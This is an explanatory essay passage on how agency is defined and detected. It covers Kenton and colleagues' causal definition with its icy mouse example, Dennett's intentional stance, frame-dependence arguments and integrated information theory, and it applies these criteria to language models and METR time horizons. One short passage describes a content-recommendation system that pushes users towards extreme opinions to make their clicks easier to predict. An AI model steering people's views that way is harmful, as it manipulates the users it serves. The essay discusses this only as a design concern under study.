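An ordinary causal model of the lawn has one variable for whether the sprinkler is on and another for how green the grass is. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. For each one, they add a mechanism variable that represents the rule determining its value. (These are unrelated to the irreducible mechanisms of IIT.) The sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is the way grass responds to water. One rule can depend on another here, unlike in earlier sections, where the transition tables were fixed.

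An experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. An object-level intervention, such as painting the lawn green after Mr Jones has decided whether to water it, changes the colour once and gives him no chance to change his policy. A mechanism intervention, such as planting grass that needs less water, changes the effect of watering from then on, so he can find out and adapt.

Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to explain the difference between mechanism and object-level interventions. A mechanism intervention applies in every trial, so the system can learn about it. The experimenter waits for the learning to settle, then infers the policy from many further trials. An object-level intervention affects only one of these later trials.

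### A mouse on ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It has three object-level variables:

- D is the direction the mouse chooses, left or right.
- X is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise.
- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

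If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The mechanism variables are M_D, the mouse's policy, M_X, which sets p, and M_U, which sets q. Changing either probability can change the best policy:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
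| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The method first finds out which variables directly affect which others. To test whether W affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W, and checks whether the probabilities for V change:

p(V | do(y), do(w)) ≠ p(V | do(y), do(w′))

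Here y is a setting of all the other variables, including the mechanism variables. If the inequality holds for at least one y, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. For the mouse, the arrows run from D to X, from X to U, and from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable. Arrows also run from M_X and M_U to M_D, because the mouse changes its policy when the ice or the placing of the cheese changes. The policy doesn't affect the ice or the placing of the cheese, so there are no arrows from M_D to M_X or M_U.

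The next step is to separate what the mouse values for its own sake from what is only a means. An arrow from M_W to M_V is "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

1. M_V still responds to M_W after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
2. M_V no longer responds to M_W after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets the first condition automatically, because U has no further effects in the model. It also meets the second condition. If the mouse ended up on a random side whatever it chose, its choice would no longer affect its chance of cheese, and moving the cheese wouldn't change its policy.

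A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism variable, a utility if one starts from its mechanism variable, and a chance variable otherwise. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, so the model contains one agent, whose goal is cheese.

Kenton and colleagues use the method to question an earlier proposal for content-recommendation systems. Such a system might push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. To remove this incentive, the proposal has the system maximise the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase the predicted clicks. But if engineers fit the predictions to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the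 predictions and therefore the system's policy. A diagram with mechanism variables shows this dependence, which an ordinary diagram of the system omits.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly, given five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
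2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts the best policy for its utility, given the policies of the others.
3. Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so they never switch without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is hard to meet, since a real mouse may learn slowly or settle for a policy that is good enough. Kenton and colleagues say that the procedure will also find decisions under weaker conditions, but may then mislabel some other variables as decisions.

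The fourth assumption matters more for the definition itself because it rules out in advance any system that adapts in the right way without being an agent. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can recover the division between decisions, utilities and chance variables if the world divides in the way the assumptions require, but not that whatever passes the test is an agent.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations. When a person and a robot assistant share a utility function, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff, and Bob's choice affects Ann's payoff. The procedure labels Ann's choice as a chance variable, even though her policy can affect her own payoff because Bob may adapt his policy to it.

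The experiments would also take a lot of work. When a reader of Zac Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022) asked how much, Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, though he hadn't considered the matter in detail. The number of pairs to test grows at that rate, but ruling out an arrow between two variables requires trying every setting of the others. With 20 two-state variables, there are 380 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other 18 variables have 262,144 joint settings.

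Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied that the work's main value is conceptual and that practical algorithms are "almost irrelevant" to it. This is a fair defence of the definition, which can clarify a thought experiment without anyone running the procedure. It also means that the work so far falls short of the paper's title, because all its examples are reasoned through on paper, without data from a real system.

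### Goals without borders

The measures in earlier sections describe the rules that a system has now, while this definition concerns how those rules would change, so the results can differ sharply. The holder fully determines its own next state, and two elements that copy each other have a causal border, but neither system is an agent under this definition because neither would change its rule if its state had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. The definition does not require the firm to have a membrane or anyone to calculate its Φ.

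Self-maintenance isn't required either. MacDermott and colleagues list adaptation, self-preservation and separation from the environment as respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent. They regard satellite navigation systems as somewhat goal-directed, although these systems do nothing to preserve themselves. They don't use "agent" for someone completely paralysed, who has no way to act, but on the constitutive accounts of autonomy that person's body is still a self-maintaining system.

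Adding a highly integrated device to a robot and cancelling the device's effects raises Φ but doesn't change how the robot would adapt, so it doesn't change whether the robot is an agent. If two networks would behave alike in all circumstances, including after a change in what their actions achieve, then either both are agents or neither is, whether or not they contain loops. Similar behaviour in the present environment isn't enough to classify two systems together, because a rock can block a pipe as well as a plumber can.

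The test identifies a goal but not where the goal came from. An employee who adapts her work to meet a target passes the test whether she or her manager chose the target. The test therefore doesn't detect autonomy in the philosophers' sense, the capacity to choose one's own goals. The method also takes the variables as given, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) objects that the method's conclusion about where an action originates depends entirely on which variables are chosen.

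### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea that agents act for reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, in which one predicts behaviour from the laws that govern the thing's parts. A chess player usually does better by assuming that a chess program wants to win than by working through its circuits. On Dennett's view, something is an agent if the intentional stance is useful for understanding it.

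Kenton and colleagues describe their definition as either an alternative to Dennett's view or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads him. On one reading, the intentional stance only has to predict what a thing actually does, and "the rock wants to block the pipe" does reasonably well. On the other, the predictions must also hold when circumstances change, and that description fails as soon as the pipe is wider. The second reading is close to the causal definition, which adds an account of which changes to make and what to look for.

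In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed a formal version of Dennett's idea, in which a system is an agent if knowing its goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only a single choice between left and right, its behaviour is too short to compress. They also object that because the method is based only on what a system actually does, it may count the rock as an agent.

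Two other formal versions concern whether interpreting a system as having beliefs and goals is consistent with how it works. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers a machine facing a decision problem in which it can't observe everything relevant, and checks whether its internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden facts and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute states that combine features of beliefs and desires, and their framework allows for some limits on a system's reasoning. A machine with a fixed program could pass a test like the one in the 2022 paper, because the test concerns how the machine works and doesn't require its program to change. Such a machine is much less likely to qualify under Kenton's definition.

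### A thermostat and a reflex

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room gets cold, which now makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

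Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton's post, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He argued that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level and mechanism variables, but that a physical system doesn't come with that division. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

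Everitt answered that humans would have evolved different reflexes in a different kind of world, so a spinal reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". On this view, the reflex's agency comes from evolution, as the thermostat's comes from its designers. He suggested reserving "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed.

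The distinction is needed because the appeal to a creation process counts too many things as agents. A carpenter would have made a hammer differently if nails were softer, so the hammer and its maker also form an agent, although the hammer is only a tool within it. Whether the rock is part of an agent also depends on its history. If it rolled into the pipe by chance, no agent is involved. But if a plumber chose it for its size, she would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so she and the rock form an agent. An experimenter with only the rock and the pipe couldn't tell these cases apart. Potter and Mitchell's criterion of historicity led to the same difficulty.

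Inheritance also affects whose goal the test finds. The reflex's adaptation would come from natural selection, so the utility would be something like the number of surviving offspring. The spinal cord doesn't have that goal, and the person whose hand jerks away from the stove may not have it either.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree and measuring how quickly it happens. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Treating adaptation as a matter of degree removes the need for a sharp line between proper and inherited agency, but an experimenter still has to decide how long to wait for a response.

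### When training stops

The same problem arises for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose an engineer trains a robot mouse on the ice with the cheese usually on the right, and it learns to go right. She then freezes its policy, so that later experience cannot change it. If she now puts the cheese on the left square nine times out of ten, the robot still goes right, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If she had trained it in the new conditions, it would have learned to go left.

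Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the learned policy, in general, is not. They accept that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Roman Leventov objected in a comment on *Discovering Agents* that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with its own creation process is a strange candidate for an agent. For example, the robot's training may have ended months ago on a computer that no longer exists, while the robot is still looking for cheese. The training explains why the robot goes right but can no longer change what it does, so someone who wants to predict what it will do tomorrow needs to know about the robot itself.

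Other recent definitions differ on whether a frozen policy counts as an agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs and achieves goals of a given difficulty often enough. A frozen policy can meet this definition, which requires competence but doesn't require the policy to change. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition. It contrasts an ordinary computer process, which has a program, with an agent, which has a "policy generator" along with goals, memory and a way of interacting with its environment. The robot that always goes right would lack a policy generator, so it wouldn't count as an agent under this definition.

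However, a system with a frozen program can sometimes still adapt, as a comparison of two more robots on the same ice shows. The first can smell where the cheese is and always heads towards it. When the cheese moves, the robot changes direction but follows the same rule, so its policy hasn't adapted. The second can't smell anything. It keeps a record of its last ten trials and changes direction whenever most of them have failed. After the engineer moves the cheese, it makes some wrong choices and then switches to the left. It would also switch if the ice began to carry it the opposite way. This robot has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve, even though nobody has altered its program.

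Whether the second robot's policy has changed depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the rule the robot follows within a trial, it has changed from "go right" to "go left". If the policy is the complete rule that determines the robot's next action from everything it has ever observed, it has stayed the same. But in a deterministic world a person's complete rule never changes either, since it already covers how she would respond to everything she might learn. If policy means the complete rule, then, nothing adapts, and the definition would exclude humans too.

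Kenton and colleagues show how to choose the narrower reading. Their example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule for the second round depends on what happened in the first. The analyst leaves out the events of the first round and merges the mechanism variables of the two rounds, which gives an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Everitt pointed Carey to this procedure as a natural way to divide the variables. If the analyst applies it to the robot with a record of its trials, the frozen program itself counts as an agent.

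The drawback is that the answer now depends on the length of a round. If a round is a single trial, the robot adapts between rounds, but if it is the robot's whole working life, the robot's record is just another input and the policy is fixed. Leventov similarly argued that there is no clear boundary between object-level and mechanism variables, because people can change a policy in response to a single event. The question of whether a trained system is an agent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how long the system has to adapt. This also applies to language models because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, users can teach them things in a prompt.

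*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) later adopted the definition for AI systems and developed it into three conditions. One is that the system can choose actions towards an objective based on information from its environment. A fixed policy can meet that condition, so whether the policy itself adapts is a separate question.

### Agents made of agents

The definition also has trouble with systems whose parts have their own goals. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The procedure correctly finds two agents, neither of which has the real reward as its utility. Yet the two together act to obtain the reward and would adapt if the way to obtain it changed.

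Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler model with one agent also describes this system, but they did not say in general when such a simplification is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a simpler model as valid if interventions on the detailed model have counterparts in the simpler one and lead to the same results. The paper proves that the one-agent model of the actor and critic meets this condition, and that the model's agent chooses the best action for obtaining the real reward.

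They also tested the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much pollution their country allows. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their baseline was a prediction of no change.

| How each country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others | 95.0% lower |
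| The median of the citizens' votes | 88.6% lower |
| The choice of one citizen picked at random | 9.3% higher |

A country that follows a random citizen is therefore hard to treat as a single agent, even though each citizen has a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and they chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

Their version of the definition counts something as an agent if its policy is always a rational response for some utility. They point out that this is too easy to satisfy, because every policy is equally good if the utility has the same value whatever happens. Even the rock would then count as a rational agent. They therefore require a "non-trivial" agent to have a policy that differs between at least two circumstances.

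This excludes the rock, but not everything that responds without a goal. For example, a river may rise faster in the rain after builders pave the land around it. The paving changes the rule relating the river's level to rainfall, and if we assign the river a constant utility, this change is as rational as any other. The second condition for a terminal arrow suits this case better. The river would respond to the paving in the same way even if its level affected nothing else, so it isn't responding for the sake of an effect.

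## Whether the border is found or chosen

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, the set of choices an observer makes before judging it. An analyst can assign a river a constant utility, decide how long a round lasts, or leave a variable out of a model, and each choice can change whether something counts as an agent. They argue that such choices are unavoidable. If they are right, no causal test can identify an agent until someone has made choices that partly determine the result.

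### Four choices

The argument starts from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. According to Abel and colleagues, an observer can't check any of these conditions without making a choice first:

1. To check that the system is separate, the observer needs a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity.
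2. To check where an action starts, the observer needs a set of causal variables. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not seem to be the source of its own fall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings, but a causal model can express this difference only if it includes the right variables.
3. To check for goals, the observer needs a principle for what counts as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward of zero whatever happens fits every system. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations.
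4. To check for adaptation, the observer needs a baseline. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues argue that each choice is arbitrary. Because an agent must meet all the conditions, they conclude that agency depends on the frame.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" presents a purely philosophical argument and leaves a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. The premises are weaker than the conclusion. The paper concludes that every measurement of agency depends on the frame, but its premise about causal variables is only that in some cases one plausible choice of variables yields an agent and another does not. Which conditions for agency a system meets can also vary between frames without changing the verdict. If a rock fails at least one condition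 in every plausible frame, it is not an agent in any of them. The argument therefore shows that a verdict can depend on the frame, and an observer has to check whether a particular verdict does.

### A robot with its memory on a card

The verdict does change for the robot mouse that learned from its failures. Suppose the robot keeps its record of failures on a card beside the ice, along with a direction, and always goes the way the card shows. After the engineer moves the cheese from the right to the left, the robot records repeated failures on the card and soon writes the other direction on it.

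If the boundary encloses the robot and the card, the rule inside it changes from "go right" to "go left" when the cheese moves, so this system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the boundary encloses only the robot, the rule inside it stays "follow the card and keep it up to date", so the robot has not adapted and is not an agent by that definition.

Both observers would predict the same movements and agree about what happens if someone erases the card. Their verdicts don't contradict each other, because they are about different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this response. They accept that choosing a boundary may seem different from the other choices, since it selects the system to be judged, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

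Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar effect of choosing variables. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer that will give correct readings. If a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, their method labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness a utility. If only the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if only the correctness is left out, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because "the rule for the thermometer" means how a blueprint becomes a thermometer in the first model and which thermometers people build in the second.

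All three models contain an agent, so the example shows that the roles of variables depend on the frame, but not that the presence of an agent does. Kenton and colleagues add that a coarser choice of variables may affect whether their method finds any agent.

### What the search takes as given

Integrated information theory seems to avoid choosing a boundary, because the analyst compares every candidate set instead of naming one in advance. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) says that defining an agent objectively requires such a search. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) says that a system with the maximum score always has a sufficient reason for its borders.

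For a given model, this is a good answer to the first of the four choices. But someone still has to build the model, which means choosing its elements, their possible states, the length of a time step and how to treat the background.

Changing only the time step can remove a border. Two elements that copy each other swap states at every step, so after two steps each has its original state back. An analyst who records them only at every second step gets the transition table of two elements that each keep their own state. Every intervention she makes at that interval will confirm this table, so she will find no border around the pair.

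The border also depends on how the background is treated. Suppose A copies B, while B copies A only if a switch in the environment is on and otherwise goes to 0. The pair has a border if the switch is held on but not if it is held off. Averaging over the two positions leaves a weaker connection from A to B. *Intrinsic units* fixes the background at its present state when calculating effects and infers its probable past states when calculating causes. This is a reasonable rule, but Aguilera and Di Paolo instead let the surroundings run normally.

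Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, examined the claim that Φ is as independent of the observer as mass or charge. One of their objections was that the earth mover's distance in IIT 3.0 requires a distance between states, which can be defined in more than one way. If two elements go from 0 and 0 to 3 and 4, the distance is 7, 5 or 4 under three standard definitions. This objection doesn't affect IIT 4.0, which no longer uses the earth mover's distance.

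Their other objections are harder to avoid. The calculation gives all past states equal weight, which is impossible for a quantity such as a neuron's voltage if it has no precise limits. It also requires that the next state depend only on the present one. To show how this can fail, Barrett and Mediano considered a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, and an observer who records only whether it is above a threshold. If the number is just above the threshold, it has a 50% chance of still being above it after the next step, but if it is further above, it is certain to be. The observer's record doesn't distinguish these cases, so "above" has no single probability of being followed by "above". A model that starts with two-state elements and a complete transition table avoids both problems, but only by assuming that the system has such a description.

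### Same cycle, different borders

The choice of elements has an even more direct effect on the border. Take two networks, each with elements A and B, that run through four states and then start again:

| Step | Loop (A, B) | Counter (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

As wholes, the two networks have the same dynamics and differ only in the labels of their third and fourth states. In the loop, A copies B, and B takes the opposite of A's state. In the counter, B alternates by itself, and A flips whenever B is on. Because A has no effect on B in the counter, a causal border encloses both elements of the loop but not both elements of the counter.

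Albantakis and Tononi demonstrated this with four elements, three standing for an agent and one for its environment. The network ran through all 16 of its states before repeating. They changed the order of the state labels, which kept the 16-state cycle but changed the connections between elements. One of the agent's three elements then alternated between 0 and 1 whatever the other elements did, and the original division into agent and environment no longer held.

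Albantakis and Tononi also examined three-element networks that run through all eight of their states. Each has 3 bits of effective information, the maximum, but they differ in integration, and some have none. Albantakis and Tononi conclude that relabelling is "far from ontologically innocent", because the relabelled network needs different mechanisms. They take this as a reason to study how a system's parts affect one another, not just its overall dynamics.

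That conclusion is right if the two tables describe two devices with different wiring, but they can also describe one device. Suppose an engineer monitoring the loop records A and a variable D, which is 1 when A and B differ. Her record reads 00, 01, 10, 11, which is the counter's sequence. She can also intervene on A and D separately, because flipping B changes D but not A, and flipping both elements changes A but not D. If she tries every combination, she will get the counter's full table and find no border around the device.

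She has a good reason to go back to A and B if each is a separate component she can flip by itself, but that reason comes from her knowledge of the device, not from Φ. Comparing the two descriptions by their scores won't help, because *Intrinsic units* doesn't allow the causal power of a basic element to count towards two units at once. If A and B are the basic elements, D can't be a unit alongside A, because it is partly made of A. If A and D are basic, the same rule excludes B. So the variables she starts with determine which description the theory allows.

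### Letting the measure choose the grain

Defenders of IIT reply that the analyst need not choose the grain either. The grain is how finely a model divides a system and its time steps. In theory, as *Integrated information theory* notes, an analyst can apply the calculation to any patch of matter, and the grain with the highest score is the real one. Albantakis and colleagues mention candidate grains from brain regions down to quarks and from minutes down to microseconds.

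This works for the copying pair, which has a φₛ of 2 at the original time step and 0 at the slower one. A single two-state element cannot score more than 1, so the pair at the original time step has the highest score, and the border returns. But the analyst can make this comparison only if her model includes the faster step. *Intrinsic units* starts from the finest elements that anyone can observe and manipulate. If "can" means "can with present instruments", a better instrument could move the border.

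The number of candidates to compare is also enormous. A larger unit must have exactly two states, and the analyst has to consider every way of sorting the histories of its parts into those two. There are 16 ways for two elements observed for one step, 65,536 for two elements observed for two steps, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for three elements observed for two steps. Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system might still have a maximum that nobody can compute, so this is a problem for using the theory and not for its claim about what exists.

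A more serious difficulty is that the highest-scoring grain depends on the measure. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* re-examines a noisy network of two elements, which an analyst can also treat as one larger unit. Under the revised measure, the larger unit scores higher at some levels of noise and the separate elements score higher at others. A researcher who selects the grain by maximising a measure therefore still has to choose the measure. This is still an improvement, because if she has to use one measure for every system, she can't adjust the grain each time to get the border she expects.

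### Relative but not arbitrary

Even if an observer can't avoid choosing a frame, the choice need not be arbitrary. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" description gives its input-output rule, while an "agent" description gives a function that it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate from its behaviour how probable each description is:

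P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

If an observer starts with even odds, and the agent description makes the observed behaviour 50 times as probable, the odds become 50 to 1 in its favour. The starting odds and the list of goals to consider are subjective, but further behaviour can show that they were poor choices. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for selecting frames. If that principle is sound, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice of frame. But prediction can't settle whether to describe the robot alone or the robot with its card, since both descriptions predict the same movements.

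*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that predicts rewards in two equally common situations. The reward is always 1 in one and always 0 in the other, but the program doesn't distinguish them and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges the situations belongs to the program, both predictions are wrong. If it belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard formula then guarantees a reward of at least −0.5 under the first boundary and at least 0.5 under the second, although the program does the same thing in both cases. It is sometimes possible to remove this dependence on the boundary.

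Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's work as evidence that important quantities depend on the boundary, but Jiang also derives a guarantee that is the same wherever the boundary lies. Nobody has derived a comparable result for agency in general, but the example shows why it is worth asking which conclusions still hold when the frame changes.

A property can also be relative to a frame and still be objective within it. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but once the frame is fixed, a passenger can be wrong about it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines an agent relative to what counts as outside, which large-scale states count as objects, how far ahead one looks, and how the system maintains itself. Comparisons between systems are valid only when these choices match, but the paper denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary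 observer effect". The analogy with speed is incomplete, though, because agency has no equivalent of the rule physics uses to convert a speed from one frame to another.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of a perspective and not of the system, and so isn't objective. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also prefers an account in which the system itself determines its actions, arguing that an observer's interpretation doesn't explain how an action begins.

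The objection is strong if any frame is as good as any other, because an observer could then make something an agent just by choosing to see it that way. It is much weaker if the frame only specifies what is being asked, as a reference frame does for speed. The robot with its card changes its rule when the cheese moves, whoever is watching. The alternative from Kagan and colleagues also needs a frame. They require an agent's rule for transforming its inputs to change as a result of its own activity, and whether the robot meets that requirement depends on whether the card is part of the robot.

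## What the criteria say about agency in AI systems

Whether an AI system meets the criteria for agency depends on which system is meant. A chatbot's name can refer to a single pass through a language model, the model repeatedly taking in its own output, a program that gives the model memory and tools, or the chip that runs all of this. The best-known figures for AI autonomy measure something else, so they don't help to choose among these four.

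### Operational autonomy

Operational autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without human input. It is close to what Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) call basic machine autonomy in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. A driverless car that finds its own route has basic machine autonomy.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the nearest thing to a standard measure, a chart called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating this time to an AI agent's probability of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, though it considers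 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The 16 hours are the time a person would need, so they don't show that the model ran unattended for that long. A 50% chance of success is also far from reliable. The figure depends on the choice of tasks, too. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and test software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

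A time horizon doesn't measure causal borders or self-determination, because METR calculates it only from how long tasks take humans and whether the AI system succeeds at them. A feed-forward replacement that gave the same outputs would have the same time horizon and a Φ of 0. A bacterium couldn't do any of the tasks, though it is the standard example of an autonomous system in biology.

### What can be known about each candidate

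Some verdicts on the four candidates follow directly from the definitions, while others would need calculations that nobody can do.

| Candidate | Follows from the definitions | Measured so far | Beyond present computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the model | Φ is 0; A is 0 if the record of inputs is long enough; no self-maintenance | Success on tasks | Which sets of units caused a given output |
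| Model that takes in its own output | A depends on where the text belongs and on random choices; no self-maintenance | A version of Φ for the text, not for the model | Φ for the model and text together |
| Program with memory and tools | No physical self-maintenance | Task length | Where any causal border lies |
| Chip | Memory cells of a common type have borders; no self-maintenance | None of the causal measures | Whether any larger border exists |

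#### One pass through the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. In a standard model, the calculation runs through a fixed series of layers, and no layer affects an earlier one during the same pass. A single pass is therefore feed-forward, and its Φ is 0 because a one-way cut from later layers to earlier ones loses nothing.

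The pass doesn't determine its own states either. Suppose a network has 100 layers, and a signal takes one step to cross each layer. The state of the whole network then depends only on the last 100 inputs, and A is 0 for an observer who has them all. An observer with a shorter record could find a high value of A, but only because the network still holds older inputs, as the two-place memory does.

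The direct causes of the output lie inside the network, as they did in the relay, but they are hard to identify. If the last layer had 4,096 two-state units, there would be about 10¹²³³ sets of units to consider as causes.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, resemble biological constraints in that they shape every pass and are unchanged by it. But no pass produces or repairs the weights, so the model lacks closure of constraints.

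A system can fail all these criteria and still be very capable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, without chain of thought, the working that a model usually writes out before it answers. Of the 37 benchmarks, 31 allowed only a single pass. The post roughly estimates the model's 50% time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. A confident estimate is difficult because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the figure isn't directly comparable with METR's because the tasks differ.

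#### The model with its own output

To write more than one token, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This creates a loop from the model to the text and back.

Counting the text as environment doesn't change the conclusion about self-determination. The text determines each pass completely, so A is 0 for an observer who can read it. Programs usually store some results from earlier passes to save time, but anyone could recalculate them from the text.

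If the text counts as part of the system, only the user's messages come from outside, and the result depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, the messages determine the entire reply, and A is again 0 for an observer with a full record of them. If it picks at random, A can be higher. Suppose a question leaves two equally probable first words, each of which leads to one fixed continuation. An observer who knows only the question can't tell which continuation the program is writing, but the text written so far determines it, so A is 1 bit. This randomness raises the same difficulty as the internal noise discussed earlier, and an engineer could remove such "autonomy" by changing one setting.

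With the text inside the border, the result for feed-forward networks no longer applies, so Φ could be above 0. But the feedback passes through one token at a time, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. By the simplified count used earlier for the copying pair, cutting the connection from the model to the text can't destroy more than that, however large the model is. Nobody can calculate the actual Φ of such a system.

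In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) calculated a version of Φ for text written by language models. They reduced the list of numbers by which the model represents each token to a smaller set, then replaced each number with 1 if it was above average and 0 otherwise. They counted the transitions between the resulting states in the text and used the frequencies as a transition table.

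The score was meant to serve as a reward in training, but a reward based on Φ worked poorly. A simpler reward, based on the part of IIT that concerns how specifically a state determines its causes and effects, shortened the models' answers by up to 31% with similar accuracy.

This procedure measures a text, not the causal structure of a model. It would have given the same score if a person had typed the same answer to the same question. Akbari and colleagues observed the transitions instead of imposing states, and they assumed that every unit was connected to every other. The data are also sparse, since ten two-state units have 1,024 joint states and an answer of 500 tokens contains only 499 transitions. Akbari and colleagues say that the features they measure don't imply that a model is conscious.

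#### A program with memory and tools

"AI agent" now usually means a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. Many also save notes for later runs.

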